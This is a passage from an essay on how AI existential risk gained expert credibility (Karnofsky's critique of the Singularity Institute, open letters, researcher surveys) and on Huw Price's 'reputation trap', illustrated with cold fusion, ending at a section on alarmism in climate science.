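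The Institute was less sure about patents and products, because publishing useful AI techniques might help someone else build a dangerous machine first. Karnofsky suggested working on something harmless, like speech recognition or translation. The Institute's worry looks more reasonable now, since the design behind modern language models came from a 2017 paper on machine translation.

Karnofsky telephoned Tallinn that May, and they discussed how an outsider could evaluate the Institute's staff, who had few technical credentials (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011, edited transcript). Tallinn, a programmer for most of his life, vouched that they were "very intelligent" and immersed in the problem. He also quoted the head of a Google team working on general AI, who had told developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

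Tallinn had relevant expertise and had looked for counterarguments, which is more than most endorsers do. But he was not very independent, because he donated to the Institute and had first heard of the problem from it. He also admitted that his knowledge of its research was limited.

Dario Amodei took part in the call as a sceptic. Tallinn had compared work on AI safety to defusing a bomb, and Amodei worried that this way of thinking was "completely off". The ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI seemed so vague to him that they might not apply to what happened. Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic and became its chief executive.

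### The critique and the reply

In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the Institute on LessWrong. He made three main objections to its arguments:

- Even if the Institute built an AI that it believed to be friendly, and a hundred experts had checked the reasoning, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%. Nobody would have tested the theory by experiment first.
- The Institute assumed that a powerful AI would be an "agent", which acts in the world to achieve a goal. Karnofsky thought it could instead be a "tool" like Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but does not drive the car.
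- The Institute's work would matter only if AI developed in a particular way. Less powerful programs might first change the world so much that earlier theories of friendliness became useless.

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* (2012), a LessWrong page that reprints for discussion the part of his critique about the organisation itself, includes a paragraph on the institute's "lack of impressive endorsements". Karnofsky thought that an organisation with such important claims would have won better support if it had argued for them well.

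People had suggested Thiel and Kurzweil to Karnofsky as impressive supporters of the Institute, but he had found no public statement in which either agreed with its specific views. Their talks at the Summit made him think they disagreed with it. Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, while Kurzweil thought safety depended on openness and strong institutions. Karnofsky thought they might support the Institute because they liked the Summit. He advised donors who cared about the cause to set money aside for it rather than give it to the Institute.

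Muehlhauser had seen a draft and agreed that many of the complaints were correct. In his July reply, he rejected the objections about AI but conceded that the one about endorsements was "generally true", despite three celebrity endorsements on the Institute's new donation page. As far as he knew, this was because the Institute hadn't tried very hard to get any. He said it was now changing that, and MIRI eventually collected many more, including a long list for a book in 2025.

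This answer did not really address Karnofsky's point. He wanted endorsements as evidence that the arguments could persuade qualified people, and endorsements from a recruitment campaign are weaker evidence of this than unsolicited ones. Muehlhauser had a better example in the leading AI textbook, whose latest edition included several pages on AI risk and discussed Yudkowsky's work. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote it, were experts with no obvious reason to do the Institute a favour, though discussing these ideas did not amount to endorsing them.

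Some LessWrong readers disliked the search for prestige. One commenter on the reprinted critique thought that "gaining credibility from a few big names is probably a bad idea", and that the Institute's academic outreach often seemed aimed at managing people's opinions. Another reader, who had often heard on the site that the Institute was a good place to donate, found the critique persuasive.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

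In September 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) that he now took the risks of advanced AI much more seriously. He explained this more fully in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. He writes that until about 2012, the Institute's lack of endorsements from people who seemed to have the right expertise was "the most important data point about it".

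He had assumed that any really important subject would have a community of experts, and that if those experts didn't support the Institute, they probably had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to publish. The argument about tools and agents was his best guess at what they were thinking.

He began to doubt this assumption in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. He got the impression that many of their colleagues were not interested in the Institute's concerns. Others were reluctant to discuss them "for fear of appearing unserious to others". Neither group necessarily had a concrete reason for dismissing the risks.

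Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, changed Karnofsky's mind the most. He had skimmed it before publication and thought its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, public figures praised it, Russell agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem, and Karnofsky heard that many of the book's points were new to people in the field. He did not find the published criticisms compelling, and no AI researcher seemed to be using his argument about tools and agents.

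Karnofsky concluded that no field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about these risks than Bostrom and the relevant staff at MIRI. He resolved to be slower to treat a lack of expert endorsements as evidence against an argument.

Karnofsky used AI researchers' views mainly to test his guess that they knew of a decisive objection. A leading researcher would probably have heard of such an objection if the field had one, even without being an expert on superintelligence. It was therefore consistent for him to conclude that there were no experts on these risks partly because an AI expert like Russell agreed with him. The reaction to Bostrom's book was good evidence that no well-known refutation existed, but if AI researchers were not experts on the risks, it was much weaker evidence that the book was right.

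Tallinn had run a smaller version of this test in 2011 by asking around for rebuttals. He got a similar result, but it was easier to dismiss because he was a donor. The book may have succeeded partly because its author was an Oxford professor. Karnofsky's comparison can't separate the effect of the author's position from the effects of the book's clearer writing and the rapid progress in AI during those years.

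He mentions several other influences. Learning about recent AI methods had convinced him that tools might be harder to build than agents, and that it would be hard to see how such systems reached their conclusions. MIRI had become better organised. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at FHI, and thought his changing social circle had played a fairly small part. He was not certain he had been right to change his mind. But by then he was directing grants at Open Philanthropy, so his judgement brought the field money as well as respectability.

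### From Asilomar to Puerto Rico

Karnofsky had guessed that AI researchers had considered the risks and rejected them. The AAAI panel had at least discussed the risks in 2008 and 2009. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including the chairs, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman. It asked the panel to examine the "myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties about AI.

They talked by email and telephone for several months and met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California. Biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on safety rules for altering genes, and Horvitz and Selman wrote that they chose the place partly because of that meeting. They also stressed that the biologists had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI researchers openly called progress in their own field somewhat disappointing.

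Only one of the panel's three subgroups dealt with the long-term fears. The others worked on nearer problems and on law and ethics. The panellists had a professional stake in the answer, and their subject was broad, covering Kurzweil's utopia and film robots as well as Good's argument. Their scepticism therefore does not show how many of them had examined Good's argument in particular. Karnofsky had the same difficulty interpreting support from Thiel and Kurzweil.

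In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute and CSER brought AI researchers and the existential risk community together for a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge, described it as a private meeting funded by Tallinn. The programme, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), shows that the hosts planned it carefully.

The scientific organising committee had eleven members, including Horvitz, Selman, Russell, Norvig and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Tallinn were not on it. The first day was mostly about law, economics and jobs. The hosts asked speakers on human-level AI to leave questions about machines' goals until four o'clock on the second afternoon, when Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk gave talks in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Yudkowsky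 and the novelist Vernor Vinge were on the panel that followed.

The guests included staff from FHI and MIRI, Google's general counsel and a researcher from GiveWell. At least five members of the AAAI panel, which had left the community out, also came. The Future of Life Institute's guest list, *The Future of AI* (2015), gives the guests' biographies in alphabetical order, so Katja Grace of MIRI appears between the founder of an AI company and a Harvard professor.

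The hosts invited no journalists and let nobody share anyone's remarks without permission. They said this would help people speak candidly. It probably did, if researchers were as afraid of seeming unserious as Karnofsky had heard. But it meant outsiders could not see what had persuaded the participants or how much they had influenced one another. Karnofsky had to rely partly on private reports from the conference.

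### A letter with room for disagreement

The conference led to an open letter, which the Future of Life Institute published on 11 January 2015. Its signers wrote that research on making AI "robust and beneficial" was "both important and timely", and that useful work could start immediately. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported more than 70 signatures from AI scientists and safety researchers, including Russell, Horvitz, all three founders of DeepMind and the president of AAAI. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser also signed.

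AAAI printed the letter in its magazine. According to an editor's note in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), nearly 7,000 people had signed by then, including many AAAI Fellows. The total on the Future of Life Institute's website later passed 8,000.

The signers had plenty of relevant expertise, but their independence is harder to assess because many had just spent a long weekend together. Four of the well-known signers, Stephen Hawking, Musk, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden and the roboticist Murray Shanahan, were also advisers to CSER. Some of the AI researchers had been interested in the subject for years. Shane Legg of DeepMind, for example, had written a doctoral thesis on theoretical models of superintelligence.

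The letter is weakest as evidence about existential risk because people could sign it for different reasons. Both a researcher who wanted fewer bugs in self-driving cars and someone who feared human extinction could sign it. Popular Science reported that even Selman, one of the letter's writers, had little fear of a machine takeover. Karnofsky, who was by then sympathetic, did not consider the letter a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments.

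The press nevertheless treated the letter as a warning of doom. Tegmark complained to Edge, a website that publishes essays by scientists, that the media had called the letter "apocalyptic" within a day. He blamed this on the commercial value of fear.

The broad wording let AI researchers say in public that safety was a proper subject for research without agreeing about superintelligence. By December 2015, ITIF, an American think tank, had accused people who worried about AI of being Luddites, and Russell and Tegmark (2015) could reply that it was attacking "expert scientists and engineers who make reasoned technical arguments". Six years earlier, the AAAI panel had used its expertise against futurists and science fiction writers. Russell and Tegmark were now claiming the same kind of authority for people who took the long-term risks seriously.

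### Asking the experts directly

Nobody knows how many people read an open letter and decided not to sign it, whereas a survey has a response rate. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran one of the first large surveys of AI researchers in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people in four groups, and 170 (31%) replied.

Among other things, they asked what the long-run effect of human-level AI would be if someone built it. Respondents divided 100% probability among five outcomes, the worst being an existential catastrophe.

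| Group | Replies | Response rate | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 18% |
| People at two conferences in Oxford on general AI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 8% |

The people who had travelled to Oxford to discuss general AI were the most likely to reply and also the most worried. They made up over two-fifths of the respondents, so the overall average of 18% was strongly influenced by people who were already interested in the subject. The most-cited authors were a better guide to what AI researchers generally thought. Their average of 8% is still alarming, but it comes from only 29 people, and the 71 who didn't reply may have thought the question silly or been busy.

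Oren Etzioni, a member of the AAAI panel, objected to Bostrom's use of such surveys and ran his own in 2016. He asked Fellows of AAAI when they expected superintelligence, and 80 of 193 (41%) replied. None expected it within ten years, about two-thirds said it would take more than twenty-five, and a quarter said it would never happen. His article had the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

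The headline went beyond the survey, because Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous, and someone who expected it in fifty years could still be worried. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe answered him in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that *Superintelligence* had been influential because of its reasoning, which Etzioni had not addressed. Their point was fair, but the community had also readily cited expert opinion when it was favourable. Tegmark told Edge that most AI researchers in Puerto Rico put the odds of human-level machines in their lifetime above 50%. That was an informal poll of invited guests, and far less representative than Etzioni's survey.

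A larger survey the same year avoided some of these problems. Grace and her colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had presented papers at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effects of human-level AI would be extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

Their other answers suggest that they had not thought about the future very systematically. They gave a median estimate of 45 years for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 122 years for when machines could take over every occupation, which means nearly the same thing. This supports Karnofsky's view that the subject had no real experts. The survey is still useful evidence that many AI researchers did not consider the community's fears absurd.

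### One sentence on extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

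The statement largely avoided the ambiguity of the 2015 letter because it explicitly mentioned extinction, so signers were unlikely to think it was only about buggy software. It did not address how likely extinction was or whether governments should respond with research grants or a ban, so signers could still disagree about both.

The signatories varied in their independence. The company heads had a commercial interest in how people saw AI, and some critics suspected them of advertising how powerful their products were. Hinton had left Google a few weeks earlier so that he could speak freely. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, had questioned the whole idea of friendly AI in the 2011 call, and a former sceptic's support is usually more persuasive than a long-standing ally's. By 2023, however, he also had a commercial interest, because he was running a company that had made safety part of its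 reputation.

### The 2026 letters

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Unlike most signers in 2015, they were watching AI systems take over a growing share of AI research in their own workplaces. Their request could also slow their employers down, which makes it less likely that they signed out of self-interest.

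The signatories' expertise did not cover everything in the letter, though, since working at an AI company teaches people little about whether governments could agree on such an effort or enforce it. Some may also have signed because their friends at work did, so the 1,100 signatures may not all reflect independent judgements. The letter was about developing the tools for a slowdown, so people who wanted one immediately could sign alongside people who only wanted it to be possible in an emergency.

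In November the Center for AI Safety organised another statement, calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused the company of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build such AI first. By the organisers' count, more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, and included Tegmark, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

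The signatories disagree widely about AI, so they are unlikely to have copied their opinions from one another and look more independent than those on most lists. But their disagreement also makes it harder to know what they meant by signing. A safety researcher might sign because Anthropic's models could kill people, and an accelerationist because the company's warnings seemed hypocritical. Their signatures therefore can't be added together as evidence that the models are dangerous. They could more easily agree that Anthropic is inconsistent, but readers can judge that for themselves by comparing the company's warnings with its conduct.

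## The reputation trap: when a bad name stops people looking

The people who signed those open letters were willing to express concern about AI publicly. Experts who say nothing are harder to interpret. They may have examined a warning and found it groundless, as Karnofsky long assumed AI researchers had, or they may have avoided it because being associated with it would hurt their careers.

Huw Price, who co-founded CSER to lend respectability to neglected risks, calls a subject a reputation trap when anyone who considers it with an open mind loses standing, so its evidence goes unexamined.

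### Price's argument

Price argues that early warnings about a new technology tend to come from the edge of science. The technology has no record of disasters to study, so the first people to describe how it might go badly wrong have to speculate, and scientists distrust speculation. A scientist who says that a fringe claim may deserve a look risks being taken for a crank too, so most stay away from such claims, whether they are true or false. People already seen as cranks can't repair their reputations by arguing, because nobody respectable is listening.

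The reputation trap usually only causes delay. Other scientists shunned Barry Marshall and Robin Warren for saying that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, but they later won a Nobel Prize. When the warning is of a catastrophe, there may not be time for such a delay, as CSER's founders had told their funder.

Price accepts that reputation traps protect ordinary research from endless distraction. He objects to them only where wrongly dismissing a claim would do far more harm than wrongly investigating it. That restriction matters because true claims, unlike false ones, tend to gather better evidence and escape the trap in the long run, so his case rests on the damage that could happen in the meantime.

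### Inductive risk

Anyone who accepts or rejects a hypothesis on incomplete evidence may be wrong, and philosophers call this inductive risk. Heather Douglas, whose work helped to inspire CSER's project on scientific culture, argues that how much evidence people should demand depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Emergency doctors examine many patients who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one who is having a heart attack is much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting more innocent ones. Douglas thinks scientists should weigh the consequences of their mistakes as everyone else does.

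The principle has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a danger has probability *p*, a false alarm does harm *F* and a missed danger does harm *M*. The expected harm is *p* × *M* if the danger is ignored and (1 − *p*) × *F* if it is treated as real. Treating it as real is better whenever *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If missing a heart attack is 99 times as bad as doing an unnecessary test, a doctor should test every patient whose chance of having one is above 1%.

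The doctor who orders that test still thinks the patient is probably fine. High stakes can make an unlikely claim worth checking without making it more likely. Price (2024) suggests the title *Big bang, low bar* as a slogan for the principle and hopes it will become as familiar as "correlation is not causation".

### How much silence tells an outsider

A reputation trap affects the evidence about a danger. Suppose an outsider gives a claimed danger a 10% chance of being real and waits to see whether any expert warns about it, but none does.

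| | Experts can speak freely | Speaking is costly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of silence if the danger is real | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Chance of silence if it is not | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Probability of danger after silence | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Probability of danger after a warning | 61% | 53% |

If experts can speak freely, the chance that the danger is real and they are silent is 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03. The chance that it is not real and they are silent is 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. The outsider should therefore lower the 10% estimate to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.855), or about 3.4%. If speaking would hurt the experts' reputations, the two chances become 0.09 and 0.891, and the estimate falls only to about 9.2%, so their silence is almost no evidence against the danger.

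An outsider who doesn't know that speaking up can damage a reputation will estimate a probability of 3.4% when the right answer is 9.2%. This error can change a decision. Price suggests that a 5% chance of interesting new physics is enough to deserve serious attention, and only the correct figure is above 5%.

A warning remains strong evidence even when speaking out puts experts' reputations at risk, but they seldom give one. With these numbers, a real danger produces a warning 70% of the time if experts can speak freely and 10% of the time if they can't. Silence never counts in a claim's favour. Here it lowers the probability of danger slightly, from 10% to 9.2%, so people are wrong to support the claim by saying that the experts must be hiding something.

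### Cold fusion

Price's main example is cold fusion, which he followed for ten years. In March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion on a table top. They had used a palladium electrode to pass a current through heavy water, which contains a heavy form of hydrogen called deuterium. They reported more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. Fusion normally needs temperatures like those inside the Sun, so a table-top method could have provided cheap and clean energy. Many laboratories tried and failed to reproduce the result, and within months most physicists thought the claim disreputable as well as false.

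Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) argue in *Gatekeeping* that this verdict came too fast. Fleischmann and Pons had published only a partial description of their experiment, so the laboratories that failed to reproduce the result didn't have full instructions. The two chemists also said that only 10–20% of their electrodes produced heat, whereas a well-known failed attempt at MIT used just one. If the chemists' figure was right, a single test would miss the effect at least 80% of the time.

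A US Department of Energy panel reported in November 1989 that it had seen no convincing evidence of a useful energy source. Messinger and colleagues think that, with so much at stake, the panel should instead have asked whether there was convincing evidence that nothing interesting was going on.

It is very hard to prove that nothing is there. The report explains why in a preamble drafted by one of the panel's chairmen, the Nobel laureate Norman Ramsey, who threatened to resign unless the report opened with it. Even cold fusion's supporters said that the experiments worked only sometimes, for unknown reasons, so they could always discount a negative result as one of the times it hadn't worked. If critics have to meet that standard, a claim like this can stay open forever.

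The panel's advice was also milder than its reputation. It opposed a special programme but was sympathetic to modest funding for careful experiments, and a second review in 2004 reached a similar conclusion. A third of the eighteen people who took part in the second review were at least somewhat convinced that nuclear reactions were occurring. Some researchers in the field complained that the funding never came.

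The journal *Nature* was much harsher. On the first anniversary of the press conference, one of its editors asked in print whether "unrestrained mockery" might have ended cold fusion sooner. *Nature* had its own credibility to protect. In June 1988 it had published results that seemed to support homeopathy, and people had criticised it for this. Messinger and colleagues suggest that the memory of this led its editor to take a hard line on cold fusion nine months later.

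The physicist David Goodstein, who had friends on both sides of the cold fusion dispute, reported that by 1994 refereed journals almost never published work in the field. Cold fusion researchers had also stopped criticising one another, because they felt under siege and didn't want to give outsiders more ammunition. In those conditions, Goodstein wrote, "crackpots flourish". This is worse than neglect, because a field's work deteriorates without critics, and its bad reputation becomes more accurate than it was at the start.

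### Price's dinner bet

Price became interested in 2011, when a physicist friend joked on Facebook about how many laws of physics were being broken in Italy. One team there had apparently found neutrinos travelling faster than light, and an engineer, Andrea Rossi, claimed that his cold fusion reactor, the E-Cat, produced commercially useful heat. The friend thought the neutrinos were the better bet, because respectable scientists had done the work. Price preferred Rossi, because physicists already know that atomic nuclei hold enormous amounts of energy, and Rossi needed only an undiscovered way to release it. They bet a dinner on it. The neutrino result soon turned out to be an error caused by a loose optical cable.

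In December 2015 Price set out the idea of the reputation trap in an essay for the online magazine *Aeon* that focused mainly on Rossi. Swedish and Italian physicists had tested Rossi's device twice and reported far more heat than a chemical reaction could produce. Rossi had an American patent and a wealthy backer, and a one-megawatt version was said to be running in Florida. Price suspected that cold fusion would soon be mainstream, though he did not call the evidence conclusive.

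The expert appointed to judge the Florida test reported that the reactor gave out many times the energy it took in. The backer's company, Industrial Heat, didn't believe it and refused to pay an $89 million success fee. Rossi sued, then dropped the case in a 2017 settlement. That November, Price went to Stockholm to watch a demonstration of the latest E-Cat, which did not inspire much confidence. By 2019 he accepted that there was evidence of dishonesty in Rossi's dealings with Industrial Heat.

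He had also bet several critics of the essay, at long odds, that within three years either Rossi or a Californian company, Brillouin Energy, would produce evidence that their device was more likely than not to work. Three physicists judged the bets in 2019 and decided against him on both devices.

Price's main claim was only that cold fusion had at least a one in twenty chance of being real and so deserved attention. The bets set a much higher bar, a probability above 50%, so losing them does not refute that claim. But the episode is more awkward for Price than he acknowledges, because he had said that readers who thought him flaky without studying the evidence were showing symptoms of the trap. Reputation, though a crude guide, led some of those readers to a better guess about Rossi than Price made after following the story for years.

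Price does not seem to have become much more cautious either. In the chapter that tells this story, written around the start of 2022 and published in 2024, he gives at least 80% credence to the claims of Clean Planet, a Japanese company that was developing industrial boilers with a manufacturer. The Japanese business press expected the boilers to go on sale in 2023. In 2026, Messinger and colleagues still described a working prototype reactor as something that might one day settle the argument.

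### Google looks again

From about 2015 Google spent $10 million on cold fusion, paying for around twelve projects and thirty researchers. It kept the programme confidential until 2019, when some of the researchers published their results in *Nature*. They found no evidence of the effect that Fleischmann and Pons reported. They detected a low level of fusion in a different experiment, with a palladium wire in a plasma of deuterium. They said they could not rule the effect out, because they had not managed to create the conditions that supporters considered most favourable.

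Other funders followed. The European Union gave two projects a total of nearly €10 million, and one of the official descriptions mentions Google's work. An agency of the US Department of Energy put about $10 million into eight projects, with more emphasis on detecting radiation than on measuring heat, because physicists find radiation harder to explain away. Messinger and colleagues see early signs of success but say the field has yet to produce an irrefutable experiment.

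A NASA team that reported fusion inside a metal in 2020 insisted that it "was not cold fusion". Price thinks they were protecting themselves. He is very probably right, but they had also changed the method by using energetic photons to set off the reaction.

Messinger and colleagues conclude that the critics may have dismissed an important technology, very probably dismissed some interesting science, and almost certainly ignored the consequences of being wrong. They acknowledge that they are not detached. Two of them work on one of the government-funded projects and have also received money from an institute whose president, according to Price's chapter, has invested in Brillouin.

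They complain that Google's teams couldn't properly repeat the old experiments either, because nobody had ever specified them in enough detail. That is a fair objection to the word "replication". But after thirty years, the field still can't tell a willing, well-funded laboratory what to do, and more courtesy from *Nature* would not have solved that problem.

Cold fusion is good evidence that reputation traps exist. The chief scientist at a US Navy laboratory said that people who had worked on it earlier considered it "a career ender", and even Google investigated it in private. Cold fusion is much weaker evidence that the traps hide important truths, because the well-funded people who did investigate it didn't find what believers had promised.

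### Which claims deserve a look

There are many fringe claims, and most are false. People competent to check a claim like Rossi's about his reactor would have to take time from other work, so a defender of Price needs a way to choose which claims to investigate.

The obvious rule for deciding whether to investigate a danger works well for ordinary risks but fails when the loss is enormous. Under this rule, an inquiry is worthwhile if the probability of the danger, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the cost of the inquiry. (Strictly, one should also multiply by the chance that the inquiry would help prevent the loss.) Suppose a study costs $1 million, and the loss is eight billion lives valued at $1 million each. The study is then worthwhile if the probability is above one in eight billion. Nobody can say whether a strange story about the end of the world is more likely than that, so almost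 every such story would pass. Anyone who wanted more attention could add future generations to the loss and lower the threshold further.

Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed mugger whose threat is so vast that even a tiny chance that it is true seems to justify handing over the money. The rule is useful only if somebody can defend the probability used in it by pointing to a mechanism, how similar claims have turned out, or the judgement of people who have studied the matter.

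Tiny probabilities are hard to defend or refute. If an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion but has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious mistake, the one in a billion figure overstates how safe anyone should feel. Estimates also vary widely among people who know the subject. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers put the risk of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000. Engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman asked afterwards put it at about 1 in 100. *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, by CSER researchers Rowe and Beard, reviews methods for estimating such risks and suggests four ways to improve practice.

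Price replies that risk managers always have to work with rough expert judgements, and that Pascal's mugging has little to do with AI, where the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. He has a point about AI, since the median machine learning researcher in the 2016 survey gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, the same figure as Price's threshold for cold fusion.

His reply helps less with a subject that is still in a reputation trap. Applying the rule requires expert judgement, and the trap drives away the experts who could provide it. This leaves only believers, who have studied the evidence but chose the subject because they found it promising, and outsiders, who mostly haven't looked. Price tries to solve this by citing the 2004 review, in which one of the eighteen reviewers (more than 5%) was completely convinced, but the share of reviewers who believe something is not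 the probability that it is true.

### Making room for mavericks

CSER's 2017 workshop on reputation was an invitation-only event at Trinity College, Cambridge, called "Risk and the Culture of Science". Douglas and other philosophers of science spoke, as did some people the organisers called "our mavericks", including Alan Smith, a British cold fusion researcher. In their announcement, the organisers asked how to protect "useful fringe-dwellers" from "science's own immune system", and whether anyone could build a "Maverick Room".

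The difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which fringe-dwellers will be useful. Price's later recommendations are mostly about manners. He wants scientists to be humbler about what they know and to treat words like "crank" and "pseudoscience" as slurs. This might make it less risky to speak up, which in the invented example makes silence more informative, but people would still have to work out whom to believe.

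The philosopher Adrian Currie focuses more on careers than on manners in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, a paper he presented at the workshop. He distinguishes "cold" searches, which work methodically through ideas close to what scientists already believe, from "hot" ones, which jump to distant ideas, and argues that modern science rewards the cold kind. Researchers depend on their peers for grants and publication, funders want to know the likely results beforehand, and the head of a large laboratory who pursues a strange idea risks the jobs of everyone in it. In a survey of more than five thousand early-career scientists, three quarters hoped to stay in science, but only three or four in every hundred British PhD students will get a permanent university post. Few people competing for those posts will risk working on an unusual idea.

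The same pressures discourage warnings from insiders. A scientist who says a new technology might be dangerous can scare off its funders and so threaten colleagues' livelihoods.

Currie doesn't think this is bad for science in general. He calls a science "well-adapted" when its incentives promote the results people want, given what the subject is like to study. Existential risks are unprecedented, they involve systems too tangled to take apart and examine, and researchers don't know which risks count as existential. He concludes that studying these risks requires hot searches. He mentions existing experiments such as American government grants for exploratory work and the journal *PLOS ONE*, which publishes any result with sound methods. But he proposes no definite reform, calls his list of causes speculative, and warns that anyone who tries new incentives risks other people's jobs.

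Unusual ideas need credible criticism as well as rewards, and the rewards are easier to provide. Currie admits that his definition of creativity doesn't clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one. Many people in cold fusion tried unlikely things, but the field lacked critics whom both sides respected. For an invention, a prize can partly make up for the lack of such critics. Price suggested one for the first reliable repetition of the Fleischmann and Pons result, which would cost the sponsor nothing until somebody succeeded. This doesn't work for a warning, because nobody can offer a prize for demonstrating a catastrophe. Somebody has to pay for the criticism before anyone knows whether the danger is real.

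### Was AI risk ever in the trap?

Some of the record from 2000 to 2015 looks like a reputation trap. Some AI researchers reportedly feared seeming unserious, and one academic was thankful for tenure.

Cold fusion fell into a deep reputation trap, but AI risk never did. The Nobel laureate Julian Schwinger submitted a paper on cold fusion to a leading physics journal in August 1989, met what he called "contempt", and resigned from the American Physical Society. Bostrom, by contrast, was running an institute at Oxford within four years of his paper on existential risk. The AAAI panel briefly discussed the community's central claim, and the standard AI textbook gave the subject several pages. These are signs that AI risk had a low reputation but its proponents could still argue back.

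Unlike cold fusion in 1989, AI risk had also never failed a public test. This was partly luck and partly a weakness, since nobody in those years could think of a good way to test its claims.

Schwinger's experience suggests that eminent supporters are not enough to rescue a subject, and Google's suggests that a rich supporter can fund research without getting results. AI risk had famous supporters and private money, but AI was also improving in ways that made the worry easier to take seriously. Cold fusion has had no comparable progress. Some subjects do become respectable without a decisive result. Kent (2025), in *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures*, recalls that writing about consciousness and physics "felt risky" 25 years earlier and is pleased by the explosion of interest since, although nobody has solved the problem. Losing a bad reputation therefore does not prove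 that a subject's claims were right.

People went on dismissing AI risk after 2015. In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called warnings of extinction "fearmongering". Price thought this was close to reckless, because the editors could not have known enough to be so sure. He may be right, but the editors were complaining that AI risk got too much attention, and a subject in a reputation trap gets very little.

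AI risk is a familiar example of a reputation trap because it got out, and true warnings that are still trapped are hard to identify, so this case doesn't show that such traps are easy to escape. Fifteen years is quick for a change in scientific reputation, but it may not have been quick enough for a danger whose date nobody knew. If machines as capable as people had arrived in 2010, the researchers who had spent years thinking about how to control them would have fitted in a seminar room.

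## Alarmism and restraint: what climate science shows

If experts overstate a danger, critics will call them alarmists, and if they understate it, people may not prepare. The early existential risk community had few past forecasts that could show which mistake scientists usually make, but climate science has many. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which advises the United Nations, has published projections since 1990, and anyone can now compare them with what happened.

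### What counts as alarmism

Alarmism means stating a danger more strongly than the evidence warrants. A scientist who calls a disaster likely when the evidence supports a 5% chance is being alarmist, even if their tone is calm.

An alarmed tone can be justified, because some findings are alarming. In 2008, the climatologist James Risbey compared climate researchers' use of words like "catastrophic", "urgent" and "irreversible" with the findings they described, and thought the usage reasonable (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, *Climate change prediction*, 2013).

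Someone who draws attention to a worst case is alarmist only if they exaggerate how likely it is, though people also mistake the attention itself for alarmism. A town can build its sea wall for a once-a-century flood without predicting one next year.

A warning can also be fair and still not come true. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, about thirty should stay dry. Seventy dry days would suggest that the forecaster was exaggerating. A single warning can't be checked this way, so a critic has to examine the evidence the forecaster had at the time.

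In January 1992, NASA scientists found much higher than normal levels of chlorine monoxide high above the Arctic, a sign that severe ozone loss might follow when sunlight returned in spring. In February, NASA warned that a major ozone hole could develop, like the one over Antarctica. But the late winter was warmer than expected, the cloud particles on which the key reactions take place did not form, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf because of "ideological environmentalism", and a scientist at another federal agency implied that NASA's work was "Chicken Little research".

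According to Brysse and colleagues, NASA's warning about an Arctic ozone hole was not alarmist, because the science behind it was sound and NASA had said only that a hole could develop. NASA became more cautious anyway, and a spokesman said it would issue no further press release "until we have a complete story to tell". In early 2011, after an unusually long cold spell, a hole did open over the Arctic, comparable to the Antarctic hole in some years.

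### Erring on the side of least drama

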